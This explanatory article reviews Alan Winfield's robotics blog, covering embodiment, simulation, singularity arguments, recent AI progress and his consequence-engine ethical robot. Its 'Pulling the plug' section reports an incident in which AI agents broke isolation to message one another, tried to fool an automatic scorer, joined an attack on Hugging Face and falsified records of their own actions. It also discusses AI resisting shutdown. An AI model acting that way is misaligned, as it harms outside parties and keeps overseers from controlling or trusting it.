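# Alan Winfield's Web Log: a roboticist's public record of his views on robots, AI and ethics

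## What the blog is and what it reports about real robots

Alan Winfield's Web Log is the personal blog of Alan Winfield, professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol. Its tagline is "Mostly, but not exclusively, about robots". Most posts concern experiments, the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence (AI), or the gap between what people believe about these machines and what the machines can do, but Winfield has also written about Linux, gravity and a video game.

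Winfield came to robotics from communications engineering. According to UWE Bristol's profile *Alan Winfield*, he earned a doctorate in digital communications from Hull in 1984, then co-founded APD Communications and led the company until he joined UWE in 1992. He later co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, wrote *Robotics: A Very Short Introduction* (2012), and chaired the group that drafted a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems for the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. Explaining science to the public also became a large part of his job. In October 2009, Winfield (2009) told his readers that he was leaving his associate dean's duties for a three-year media fellowship and taking over UWE's Science Communication Unit, which he directed until 2016.

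The first post is dated 1 January 2006. Winfield (2006) said he started the blog out of a bit of vanity, a belief that academics should exchange ideas freely, and curiosity about the internet as a collective memory that was changing how people work and live. The archive now holds roughly two hundred posts. He posted once or twice a month in 2013, but less often later. After *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), which proposed a common format for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder, he posted nothing for 21 months. He resumed in February 2024 with a short account of a staged robot accident, returned to the accident that August in *New paper* (2024), and added three more posts by July 2025.

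Robohub, a website of robotics news and comment, also published some of Winfield's posts. Its *EU perspectives* page dates his October 2014 post on the politics of robotics to late January 2015, about three months after the original. Robohub ran his answer to a question about the first comet landing more than two weeks before he posted it on his blog. It even ran *Memories of Skyrim* (2013), in which he wonders why his memories of a video game's landscape feel like memories of real places.

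### The vocabulary

When a visitor to the laboratory asked what a robot is, everyone gave a different answer. Winfield then defined a robot as a self-contained artificial machine that can sense its environment and act purposefully in it or on it. He wanted to avoid dictionary definitions that describe servile machines doing preprogrammed tasks, since many research robots learn or evolve their behaviour. Because such a machine both senses and acts, its movements change what it senses next, so even a simple robot can behave unpredictably outside a tidy laboratory.

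Embodiment is the view that intelligence depends on having a body and acting in the world, not on software alone. Winfield held a version of it from the blog's first month, when he wrote that brains are control systems for bodies. Winfield (2013), in *Soft Robotics in Space*, described a later example, a gripper that Heinrich Jaeger, Hod Lipson and co-workers made by putting ground coffee in a latex balloon. The loose coffee flows around whatever the balloon presses on, and when a pump draws the air out, the coffee sets hard and holds the object. A conventional gripper needs precise control to pick up an awkwardly shaped rock, but in this one the coffee's fit around the rock replaces that control.

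Winfield also makes a much stronger claim, that true AI will come only from evolving bodies and minds together. The coffee gripper shows that a well-chosen body can reduce the work the software has to do, but not that software without a body must fall short of true AI. Winfield conceded that nobody had demonstrated the full cycle of robot evolution he was proposing, and in *Robot Bodies and how to Evolve them* (2014) he could still count only a handful of real robots with evolved bodies.

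The other two terms, robot ethics and machine ethics, sound alike but mean different things. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) distinguishes robot ethics, which is for the people who design, sell and use robots, from machine ethics, which is the attempt to build machines that themselves choose actions on ethical grounds. He regards robot ethics as far more pressing, because driverless cars, care robots and smart toys are arriving now, while machine ethics remains basic research by a small group of scholars, himself included.

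### Open science

Winfield thinks that blogging is part of doing science properly. In November 2014 he sorted open science into three levels. Level 0 is one-way communication, in which scientists publish freely available papers with the data and source code that others need to reproduce the work. Level 1 adds blogging and social media, so that the public can respond. Level 2 is open notebook science, where a team makes its whole process public, including bad ideas and failures. He admitted that he had never done level 2, because he lacked the time and resources and not everyone on his teams thought it was a good idea. Open science slows projects down, and he would accept budgets a quarter larger to pay for it.

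Winfield knew from experience how much work it takes to share research data. The artificial culture project, a study of imitation among robots, had planned to put everything on the web live, partly in the hope that outsiders would help interpret the results. Winfield (2010) called this plan "hopelessly naive". Nobody had budgeted for the work, so he built the pages in spare moments with free tools. Serious experiments began in March 2010, but the first data did not go up until late October. Part of the delay came from deciding how to organise the files. The rest came from a reluctance that Winfield could not quite explain, though he suspected he was afraid that someone would call the data trivial.

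Winfield's colleague Frances Griffiths argued on the Artificial Culture Project (2010) blog that openness makes scientists more directly accountable to the public and lets other people check their analysis. That is true only if other people can understand what they find. Winfield pointed out that data sets are meaningless numbers until somebody explains what each field means, what each run was for and which hypothesis it tested, and that writing this explanation is the laborious part. He added that he would not mind if nobody ever looked, because openness is a virtue in itself. With that, he more or less gives up the practical case for the project's website and relies on the moral one. The better practical case is for level 1, where he found that readers' questions made him think in ways that specialists' questions did not.

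### What people expect of robots

The blog's most developed complaint is that real robots do far less than people think. In *A Crisis of Expectations*, Winfield (2013) described three "expectation gaps", beginning with the public's. He suggested that people asked to name a robot will probably think of one from a film, and will take longer to name a real one. The press widens the gap with headlines about robots that think, feel or love. Winfield blamed roboticists for some of this. They use "intelligent robot" as shorthand for a robot that behaves as if it were intelligent, and if they forget to explain the "as if" to journalists, journalists are likely to leave it out.

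The remaining gap concerns funders. Governments and funding bodies want solutions to serious problems, the most adventurous proposals tend to win, and robotics has few accepted benchmarks. A team can therefore spend three years building a robot that nobody can show to be better than those that existed at the start. Winfield thought over-promising had become almost compulsory in grant applications, and he feared that funders would eventually lose patience and bring on another "AI winter", a collapse in research money after a period of hype. Britain had already been through one in the 1970s, when AI research lost nearly all of its support in 1974 after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical survey of the field.

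Winfield's evidence for the public gap is thin, because he proposed a test but reported no results from it. His criticism of grant proposals deserves more weight, because he writes and reviews them and included himself in the criticism. He also hedged his forecast of a robotics winter, which he thought might well not come because the British government had just named robotics among eight strategic technologies and European funding looked healthy. No winter came, and by 2025 he was lecturing on the energy and water that a booming AI industry consumes.

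The readers' comments under that post contain the best addition to the argument. A speech technology researcher wrote that speech recognition had gone through at least three rounds of over-promising and funding cuts, and that strict evaluation on shared data sets had since made unsupported claims impossible. It had also made researchers timid, because new ideas usually work badly at first and nobody wanted to risk their funding on one. Winfield, who had not known about this, replied that robotics needed exactly this kind of evaluation. Another reader told him he was fighting a battle he could never win, and noted that robot vacuum cleaners sold in their millions although few could map a floor. That is a reasonable objection to Winfield's whole complaint, because people may buy and enjoy a limited machine without much caring how limited it is.

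### The lesson from Fukushima

Six months later Winfield revised his account of why intelligent mobile robots were so scarce outside laboratories. He had usually said that the technology was not ready or that nobody had found the application that would make it indispensable. At a workshop for euRathlon, a European contest for disaster-response robots, he heard Shinji Kawatsuma of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency describe the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Kawatsuma's team had robots but lacked procedures for using them in an emergency, vehicles that could carry them along roads covered in tsunami debris, links with the other emergency services, and operators with enough practice to drive them in a disaster. Kawatsuma advised building robot systems that include operator training, rather than just robots.

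Winfield declared that his earlier answers had all been wrong. That was a little harsh and too sweeping. In May 2013 he had already asked why fire engines do not carry a remotely operated robot as standard, and had answered that the obstacles were human: training, experience and changed procedures. Kawatsuma's account is also strong evidence only about emergency robots, for which capable machines already exist. It provides little evidence about robots that must work alone in unfamiliar places. When Winfield wrote about mining comets the following year, he described the adaptive, self-repairing machines needed for it as still in their infancy. The lesson from Fukushima adds a second reason why robots disappoint, but it does not refute the first.

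### Two robots that learn from each other

Much of the laboratory work described on the blog uses the e-puck, a robot a little over five centimetres tall with a camera, microphones, a speaker and infra-red proximity sensors. In *An e-puck outing*, Winfield (2007) admitted that he had sat down for an evening's light programming, thinking "little robot - how hard can it be", and had found a complex system that he would need time to learn. That same month he estimated that robots in general were about as intelligent as insects.

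Insects are also the model for swarm robotics, the study of many simple robots that achieve something together without central control. Each robot responds only to what it can sense nearby, and the group's behaviour emerges from these local responses. Robohub's *Dependable swarms with Alan Winfield* (2010) explains this using the example of ants and termites. Winfield (2011) described a demonstration in which e-pucks were supposed to flock but kept losing one another or splitting into several small flocks. The robots relied on infra-red sensors, and infra-red light in the room constantly confused their sensors.

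In November 2013 Winfield reported an experiment that shows on a small scale how such a group can learn. Mehmet Erbas, then a doctoral student, designed the method and published it with Winfield and Larry Bull in the journal *Adaptive Behavior*. Two e-pucks, each in its own compartment, had to learn a route from the top right corner to the bottom left. They used reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries many actions, receives feedback on whether each one brought it closer to the goal, and becomes more likely to repeat those that did. Every so often one robot stopped, drove to a small opening in the other's compartment and watched for a few minutes. It copied a fragment of the movement it saw, returned to its compartment and added the fragment to its own trial and error.

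A robot needed about 360 minutes to learn the route without watching another robot, but only about 60 when it could watch one that had already mastered the task. The expert had already spent six hours learning, so on these figures it takes about seven hours to train both robots, whereas two robots learning separately at the same time would both finish in six. Watching does reduce total robot time, from twelve hours to seven.

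The trial in which both robots started as novices is the more interesting one for swarms. Each robot still learned faster than it would have alone, though by a smaller margin. Nobody directed the pair from outside, and each robot learned only from its own experience and what it saw through the opening. Swarms work on the same principle, but with more robots.

One robot never imitates another exactly, and the researchers were surprised to find that a miscopied move was occasionally better than the original. A plausible explanation is that a copying error acts as another random variation, which the robot can then keep or discard through trial and error. Winfield also suggested that mistakes may speed up learning in human groups, but an experiment with two robots and one short route cannot establish that.

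### Why he rejects papers based on simulation

Erbas and his colleagues tested their method on real robots as well as in simulation, and Winfield is critical of researchers who use only simulation. In an open letter of November 2014, he warned them that he would probably recommend rejecting their papers, because every simulation paper he had reviewed in the previous couple of years had been flawed. In his account, the typical author proposes an algorithm, runs it in a simulator, and concludes from the results that it works. Often the paper does not name the simulator. If the researchers wrote their own, they do not explain how they checked it, and nobody can repeat the work without the code. They may also not say whether the simulated robot has a body and sensors or is just a point moving in space.

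These complaints stem from what roboticists call the reality gap, the difference between a simulated robot in a simplified world and a real one in a real room. The e-pucks that could not hold a flock together illustrate this gap, since a simulator that left out the stray infra-red light would have shown them staying together. Winfield especially distrusts animation, and makes his students turn it off and show him graphs, because shadows and reflections borrowed from video games persuade people that they are watching something real.

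He then admitted making most of the same mistakes himself. One of his most cited papers, by then about fifteen years old, relied on a simple home-made simulation, with little or no explanation of how he had validated it. He said this had been acceptable at the time but no longer was.

Winfield asks researchers to treat a simulation like any other scientific instrument, by calibrating it for the job and saying how its limits may have affected the results. He still accepts the use of simulators, which he and other roboticists relied on. As far as he knew, every project that had evolved a physical robot body had run the evolution in simulation and built only the winner. The Symbrion project had hoped to evolve robots entirely in hardware, but it had limited success. Winfield had also just built a robot that used an internal simulator to choose its actions.

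## Will machines match or threaten humans?

Winfield's complaint that people expect too much of robots also led him to predict that they would not be smarter than humans by 2029. In February 2014 the Observer interviewed Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had recently become a director of engineering at Google, and other outlets reported in headlines that robots would outsmart their makers in 2029. Winfield replied in *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* that Kurzweil was "profoundly wrong". That August he addressed the larger fear that such machines might end human civilisation.

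### Why not by 2029

Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, and Kurzweil expects machines to reach human-level intelligence as that growth continues. Winfield's main objection is that computing power is not enough without a design. He wrote that building a cathedral takes plenty of marble, but also a plan and the skill to carry it out.

His other reasons describe what the plan lacks. People have several kinds of intelligence, including logical, emotional and social, so it is unclear what "as smart as humans" means. Intelligence also depends on a body, and engineers do not know how to design body and mind together. It takes years and a great deal of nurture to develop, so even a robot built in 2014 with full human potential might not have grown up by 2029. Finally, people can apply what they learn in one setting to a completely different problem, which no machine could do. That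 ability is the core of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across tasks as broadly as a person can. Winfield would have accepted a robot that behaved intelligently without being conscious.

He added that no very large research project was working on all these problems together. A European proposal called Robot Companions was shortlisted for ten years of funding but did not get it.

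Winfield suggested that Kurzweil wants the forecast to come true because he hopes to live to see it, and in August he described believers in a benevolent superintelligence as wealthy middle-aged men in search of immortality. This point is weak because such motives may explain why some people like the idea, but they don't affect whether those people are right.

### General ability without a body

By late 2026 the claim about general learning was clearly out of date. In 2014 Winfield could fairly say that existing AI systems, from chess programs to driverless cars, were each good at just one thing. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a large language model (a program that learns mainly from enormous amounts of text). Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that it could format legal documents and build a 3D model of a car's transmission.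 An OpenAI employee also connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and by its fifth attempt it had made a very good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. It briefly ranked first on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specifically for robots.

Winfield's point about childhood assumed that each machine would have to grow up separately, but engineers can copy what one machine's software has learned. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes tests in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. A model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then started each of ten new scenes with a fresh copy of those files.

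In every navigation trial, the models walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, and most could usually play a full melody on a toy piano. The models did much worse at housework. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 trials, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in 43.

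Winfield's rules about simulators are a reason for caution here, but tests on real robots also show rapid progress. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate a two-armed robot on sixteen tasks, with thirty attempts at each. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

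The theory that general ability comes from having a body now looks wrong. Programs without bodies learned enough from text to write code, and then to operate robot bodies that nobody had designed alongside them. Defenders of embodiment can reply, probably correctly, that the programs got their knowledge of the physical world from text written by people with bodies. But anyone who makes this reply concedes that the machine itself can do without a body.

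Embodiment is much more convincing as advice about building good robots. Williams notes that Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, and quotes Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, who thinks it is too slow to react to sudden changes. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes an article by Samuel Greengard in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further, saying that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics.

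Roboticists have also overestimated what a robot's body needs. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator admits that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but robots without one learned both tasks from demonstrations by human operators.

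Winfield's forecast was about robots, and 2029 has not arrived, so it could still come true, but it looks much less safe than it did. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground projects that, if the recent pace holds, the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Three months is a short basis for such a projection, and Playground acknowledges that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

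Winfield's point that intelligence is many different things has held up best. GPT-6.2 Astra performed perfectly on the abacus and the toy piano but could not do the laundry. Because machines' abilities are this uneven, there may never be a single year in which they match people.

### The energy cost of evolving a mind

In July 2014 Winfield made a separate argument against one route to human-level AI, artificial evolution, by asking how much energy it would take. Evolution is attractive because nobody has to understand intelligence. Engineers set the starting conditions, test many candidates and breed from the best. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if this produced an AI, people would probably soon be able to improve the evolutionary algorithm and get a better AI.

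He put the cost of simulating and testing something with a brain as complex as a human's at around 10^14 kilojoules, or 0.1 exajoules (EJ). Humanity used about 539 EJ in 2010, so one such test would consume the world's energy supply for more than an hour and a half. Evolution needs many candidates over many generations, other species evolving alongside them, and repeated runs because most would fail. Winfield allowed a factor of a million for all of this:

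0.1 EJ × 1,000,000 = 100,000 EJ

100,000 EJ ÷ 539 EJ a year ≈ 186 years

He rounded the answer to about 200 years of humanity's entire energy use. He rightly called the factor of a million very optimistic, since a hundred candidates, a hundred generations, ten species and ten runs already multiply to a million. The energy needed for each test is easier to dispute. If better hardware and simulators cut it a thousandfold, the total would fall to 100 EJ, or about ten weeks of the world's energy use in 2010, which is still an absurd amount for one project.

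The estimate is a good argument against evolving a mind from scratch, but Winfield also listed two other routes, designing a mind and reverse-engineering one. The developers of language models avoided repeating most of evolution by training their programs on text that people had written.

### A chain of five ifs

The August article first appeared in the Observer, and then on the blog as *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*. The singularity is the supposed point at which AI smarter than people improves itself rapidly and the future becomes unpredictable. Winfield argued that it would threaten humanity only if five things all happened:

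- people build AI equal to a human
- that AI comes to understand fully how it works
- it improves itself until it is superintelligent
- the superintelligent AI starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice
- people fail to pull the plug

He concluded that the risk was "not impossible" but "improbable". That conclusion depends on the probability of each step, and he gave none. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%, which would still be alarming as the chance of losing civilisation. At 90% each, it is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A long list of conditions can make an outcome feel remote even when it is more likely than not.

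The list also leaves out shortcuts. People working with AI could build a superintelligent system even if no AI had ever fully understood itself, in which case the second condition would be unnecessary.

"Privileging the hypothesis" means giving one possibility more attention than the alternatives without evidence that it deserves it. Winfield asked readers to imagine someone who raises the possibility of faster-than-light travel within a century and then describes all the disasters its misuse might cause. They would soon want to stop the research and forget about climate change. He thought AGI was at least as far off as practical faster-than-light travel, because physicists have candidate designs for a faster-than-light drive, while nobody has a theory of general intelligence.

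This comparison was poor even in 2014. Evolution produced general intelligence in people without any theory, whereas nobody has observed anything travelling faster than light. The comparison is even weaker now, because engineers have since built systems with very broad abilities and still have no agreed theory of intelligence.

Winfield shared part of the worry. He had heard the philosopher Nick Bostrom explain on a Guardian podcast that building superintelligent AI and controlling it are separate problems, and that hardly anyone was working on control. Winfield agreed "100%" and counted himself among the few who were. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a capable system, even one without malice, a reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off, because both help it reach the goal. If Bostrom is right, the last two steps in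 Winfield's chain become much more likely once the first three have happened.

### Whether each gain is harder than the last

In his notes to the article, Winfield gave two reasons to doubt that an AI could improve itself rapidly. He thought an AI as clever as most people would not be clever enough, because it would need everything its design team knew as well as insights the team had missed. He also thought each increase in intelligence would be harder to achieve than the one before, which would slow the improvement.

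Since 2026 there has been direct evidence on both points. In September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a proposal for tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and used Claude both to study how staff did them and, in a separate role, to grade how automated they were, so the exact percentage deserves some suspicion.

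METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provided an outside check in November. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

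METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. That supports Winfield's point about marble and cathedrals, although AI is now helping to design AI. There is less evidence for the brake he described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR as having observed neither bottlenecks nor strong diminishing returns.

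Winfield may still be right that each gain is harder than the last, because progress also depends on how fast research effort grows. Suppose each advance is 1.5 times as hard as the one before. If each also doubles the available effort, because better AI does more of the work, the next advance takes three quarters as long (1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75) and progress speeds up. If each increases effort by only 20%, the next takes 25% longer (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25) and progress slows down. METR's findings suggest that effort at Anthropic is currently growing faster than difficulty.

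Nobody knows whether this acceleration will last. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But a doubled pace at one company, measured mostly on tasks with clear answers, is weak evidence that it will compound. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. The intelligence explosion that Winfield called very unlikely has not happened, but AI has already sped up the work of the people building it, which his reasons for expecting a brake failed to predict.

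### Pulling the plug

Winfield listed failure to pull the plug as one of his conditions but did not discuss how it might happen. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

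Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, rather than an act of malice. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. This is roughly the behaviour to expect from Bostrom's argument, although these systems were far short of superintelligence and were only trying to get a passing score.

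The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI had the means to switch them off. But they had been exchanging messages for more than three days when many of their runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The incident therefore does not show that people noticed the danger and stopped it in time. The agents had also worked on altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful small-scale falsification. People need to know what a system is doing to switch it off in time, and they learn that largely from such records.

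OpenAI could still stop its own work after the incident. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. Winfield's final condition still protects people for now, but less reliably than his phrase suggests.

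### From "improbable" to "No"

In June 2025 Winfield returned to the subject in a talk at the Swindon Science Cafe. He described a middle way that the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed that February, between no AI and AGI that nobody can control. The United States and China would each adopt national safety standards that prevented their own companies from building AGI. Companies could still build "tool AI" with guaranteed safety, which Tegmark expected to bring unprecedented prosperity. Winfield thought that rather optimistic.

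He then asked whether AI itself poses an existential threat, and answered "No". He said he feared human stupidity much more than artificial intelligence, and turned to the energy and labour that AI requires. In 2014 he had called the risk improbable and recommended being "a little worried". In his notes for the 2025 talk, he gives no new argument for the firmer answer and repeats his 2014 description of the singularity's believers and doomsayers almost word for word. Tegmark's proposal deserved more of a reply, because it requires only that AGI be possible, even if it is distant, and that nobody yet know how to control it. Winfield had accepted both points in 2014.

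Some of the people building these systems are less sure than Winfield is. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", given the uncertainties about alignment (whether AI systems will do what people intend). Anthropic sells AI and may benefit when people think it is powerful, but Kaplan is also proposing limits that would slow the company down.

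Winfield's contrast between human stupidity and artificial intelligence also does not hold in the OpenAI incident. People had unknowingly set impossible tasks and left the agents a way to communicate, and the agents then organised an attack nobody had asked for.

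## Can a robot be ethical, and should anyone build one?

Machine ethics aims to build machines that would refuse to join an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Winfield first believed that an ethical robot was impossible, then built a simple one and argued for building more, and now thinks people probably shouldn't build them.

### From sceptic to believer

Winfield wrote in his introductory book on robotics that robots cannot be ethical. Two years later, in October 2013, he announced that he had "completely changed" his mind. He described the change as a slow conversion rather than an epiphany, and thanked his collaborator Michael Fisher for doggedly arguing with him.

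By then he had in mind a robot that could simulate its next actions before taking them and reject the unsafe ones. He thought it would be surprisingly easy to make the same robot consider harm to people nearby. The idea grew out of work on safety. In *Can a robot develop feelings and emotions?*, Winfield (2011) had mentioned a student who was trying to give a robot a sense of safety, so that it would stop itself from doing things that might hurt someone.

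In his 2025 talk, Winfield said he had thought an ethical robot impossible until 2014. His blog shows that he changed his mind a few months earlier, before Christian Blum, the visiting doctoral student who programmed the robot, joined the laboratory in January 2014. An argument had persuaded him, and the experiments tested what he already believed.

### The consequence engine

Blum built what Winfield calls a consequence engine, a simulator inside a robot that predicts the results of each possible next action. It contains models of the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby, and an exact copy of the robot's controller. Every half second it takes everyone's current position and simulates about 30 possible actions, each roughly 70 centimetres ahead. It scores each predicted outcome for the robot and for the person, from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous). It then blocks the actions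 with bad outcomes, and the robot's ordinary controller chooses from the rest.

Winfield stressed that the engine only tells the robot what not to do. That distinction disappears when it blocks every action but one.

Winfield connected the design to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how intelligence evolved. Dennett's "Skinnerian" creatures have to try an action to find out that it is bad, and the attempt can kill them. His "Popperian" creatures can discard a bad action without trying it. Winfield described the robot as an artificial Popperian creature.

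The robot follows one ethical rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot may take any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it must take the action least dangerous for the person. Winfield noticed how closely this resembles the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human being and requires it to step in rather than, "through inaction", let one come to harm.

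Suppose that someone is about to walk into a hole, and a robot nearby can stand still, turn left, go straight ahead or turn right. Going straight ahead would take the robot into the hole too. Turning right would make it collide with the person, and Winfield scores a collision as 4. If a fall scores 10, the choice looks like this:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
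| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |

The robot would stand still or turn left if it were alone. When the person is there, the rule makes the robot collide with the person, because no other action keeps them out of the hole.

Winfield's 2025 slides also describe the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined score. That gives the same answer here, since 8 is less than 10. But if the robot could block the person only by falling in itself, the scores would be 10 for the robot and 4 for the person. The total of 14 is more than the 10 for standing still, so a robot that added the scores would let the person fall. Winfield's 2014 version of the rule puts the person first, as do Asimov's laws.

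### One person, then two

The experiments used e-pucks, the small robots from the learning experiment. One, the ethical robot, carried the consequence engine, and another acted as a proxy human, standing in for a person. When the ethical robot was alone, it steered round the hole to its goal. When the proxy human headed for the hole, the ethical robot left its route and moved into its path. The proxy human's collision avoidance then turned it aside, and the ethical robot returned to its route. The ethical robot succeeded in every run.

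The researchers felt that a paper needed more than "we built it and it works just fine", so they added a second proxy human, also heading for the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield saw on the videos that the robot failed because it would start towards one proxy human, detect the other, change course, and lose the time it needed to reach either.

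In total, the robot saved 22 of the 66 proxy humans. Winfield thought there was clearly time to rescue one in the runs where it saved neither, so a robot that picked one at random and kept going should have saved at least 33. He had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between them, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That is reasonable for deciding whom to save, but making the robot stick with its choice is ordinary engineering. A robot that reconsiders everything twice a second needs something to keep it from switching. The dithering is therefore better evidence of a gap in the control system than of anything about moral dilemmas.

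The robot's perfect score with one proxy human is also somewhat less impressive than it sounds. The hole was imaginary, and the researchers told the robot where it was. The proxy human walked straight towards it and reliably swerved when something got in the way, which people may not do. The simulator was too demanding for the e-puck, so it ran on a laptop connected over Wi-Fi. Winfield did use real robots, as he asks others to do, and he called the result a proof of principle. But a useful ethical robot would have to recognise danger and predict what people will do, and the experiment made both easy.

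His colleague Dieter Vanderelst later repeated the tests with NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. In *Could we make a moral machine?*, Winfield (2016) said the biggest lesson, which surprised him, was that "robots don't need to be sentient to be ethical".

### How ethical was it?

The philosopher James Moor divided ethical agents into four kinds. In Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, they are:

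- ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time
- implicit ethical agents, with safety or security built into their design, such as a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out
- explicit ethical agents, which can process ethical information about many situations and work out what to do
- full ethical agents, which also have features such as consciousness and free will, as normal adult humans do

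In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield classed his robot as an explicit ethical agent because it evaluates the consequences of its options and uses a rule to choose between them. He admitted that it cannot depart from the rule or justify what it did, and called it an "ethical zombie". He also quoted the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought that any plausible moral theory must give consequences some weight. She wrote that the robot can therefore attend to one kind of moral consideration, even if nobody should claim that it can choose the right action all things considered.

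Reilly-Cooper's verdict is fair, but Winfield's is generous. Moor expects an explicit agent to handle a variety of situations and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. Winfield's robot had one rule for one kind of danger, and often rescued nobody when two people needed help. It compared possible futures rather than just reacting automatically, but it fell some way short of Moor's description.

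Winfield also believes that the e-puck trial was the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot, but his earlier writing is more careful. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) listed two efforts to give real robots limited moral principles, the earlier by Michael and Susan Anderson in 2010.

Winfield makes another slip in the 2025 slides by reversing the labels "top down" and "bottom up". He says that Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial Morality*, called ethics learned by training "top down" and ethics based on rules "bottom up", and he describes his own work as bottom-up. But in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach says that top-down approaches start from rules or theories, while in bottom-up approaches the machine learns from experience. One of his examples of a top-down approach is Asimov's laws, which Winfield's robot resembles.

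### Why build one?

Wallach argues that in simple jobs, designers can foresee every situation and program a suitable response, but a robot likely to meet unforeseen situations needs some way of evaluating its options. The alternative is to stop giving autonomous machines an ever wider range of work. In their book *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Colin Allen asked whether people have a duty to try to build such robots, and Winfield summarises their answer as a qualified yes.

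In 2013 Winfield concluded that the benefits of building ethical robots far outweighed the hazards. He wrote that the alternative was amoral robots, and that even a minimally ethical robot might earn more trust from its users. He did worry that people might feel a machine with some moral agency deserved rights. In *Rights for robots?* (2007), he had dismissed the idea of robots having rights within 20 to 25 years as absurd, though he did not rule out robot rights in principle.

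*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) makes a more modest case. Many ethical choices are not matters of life and death, and developers can start with examples where ethicists already agree on the right action, then derive a principle for a machine that works in one field. I think this is the most practical argument for machine ethics, because nobody has to settle moral philosophy first. The paper also suggests that machines could behave better than people, who evolved to favour themselves and their own group. That was more plausible for machines with hand-written rules than it is for machines that learn from human writing.

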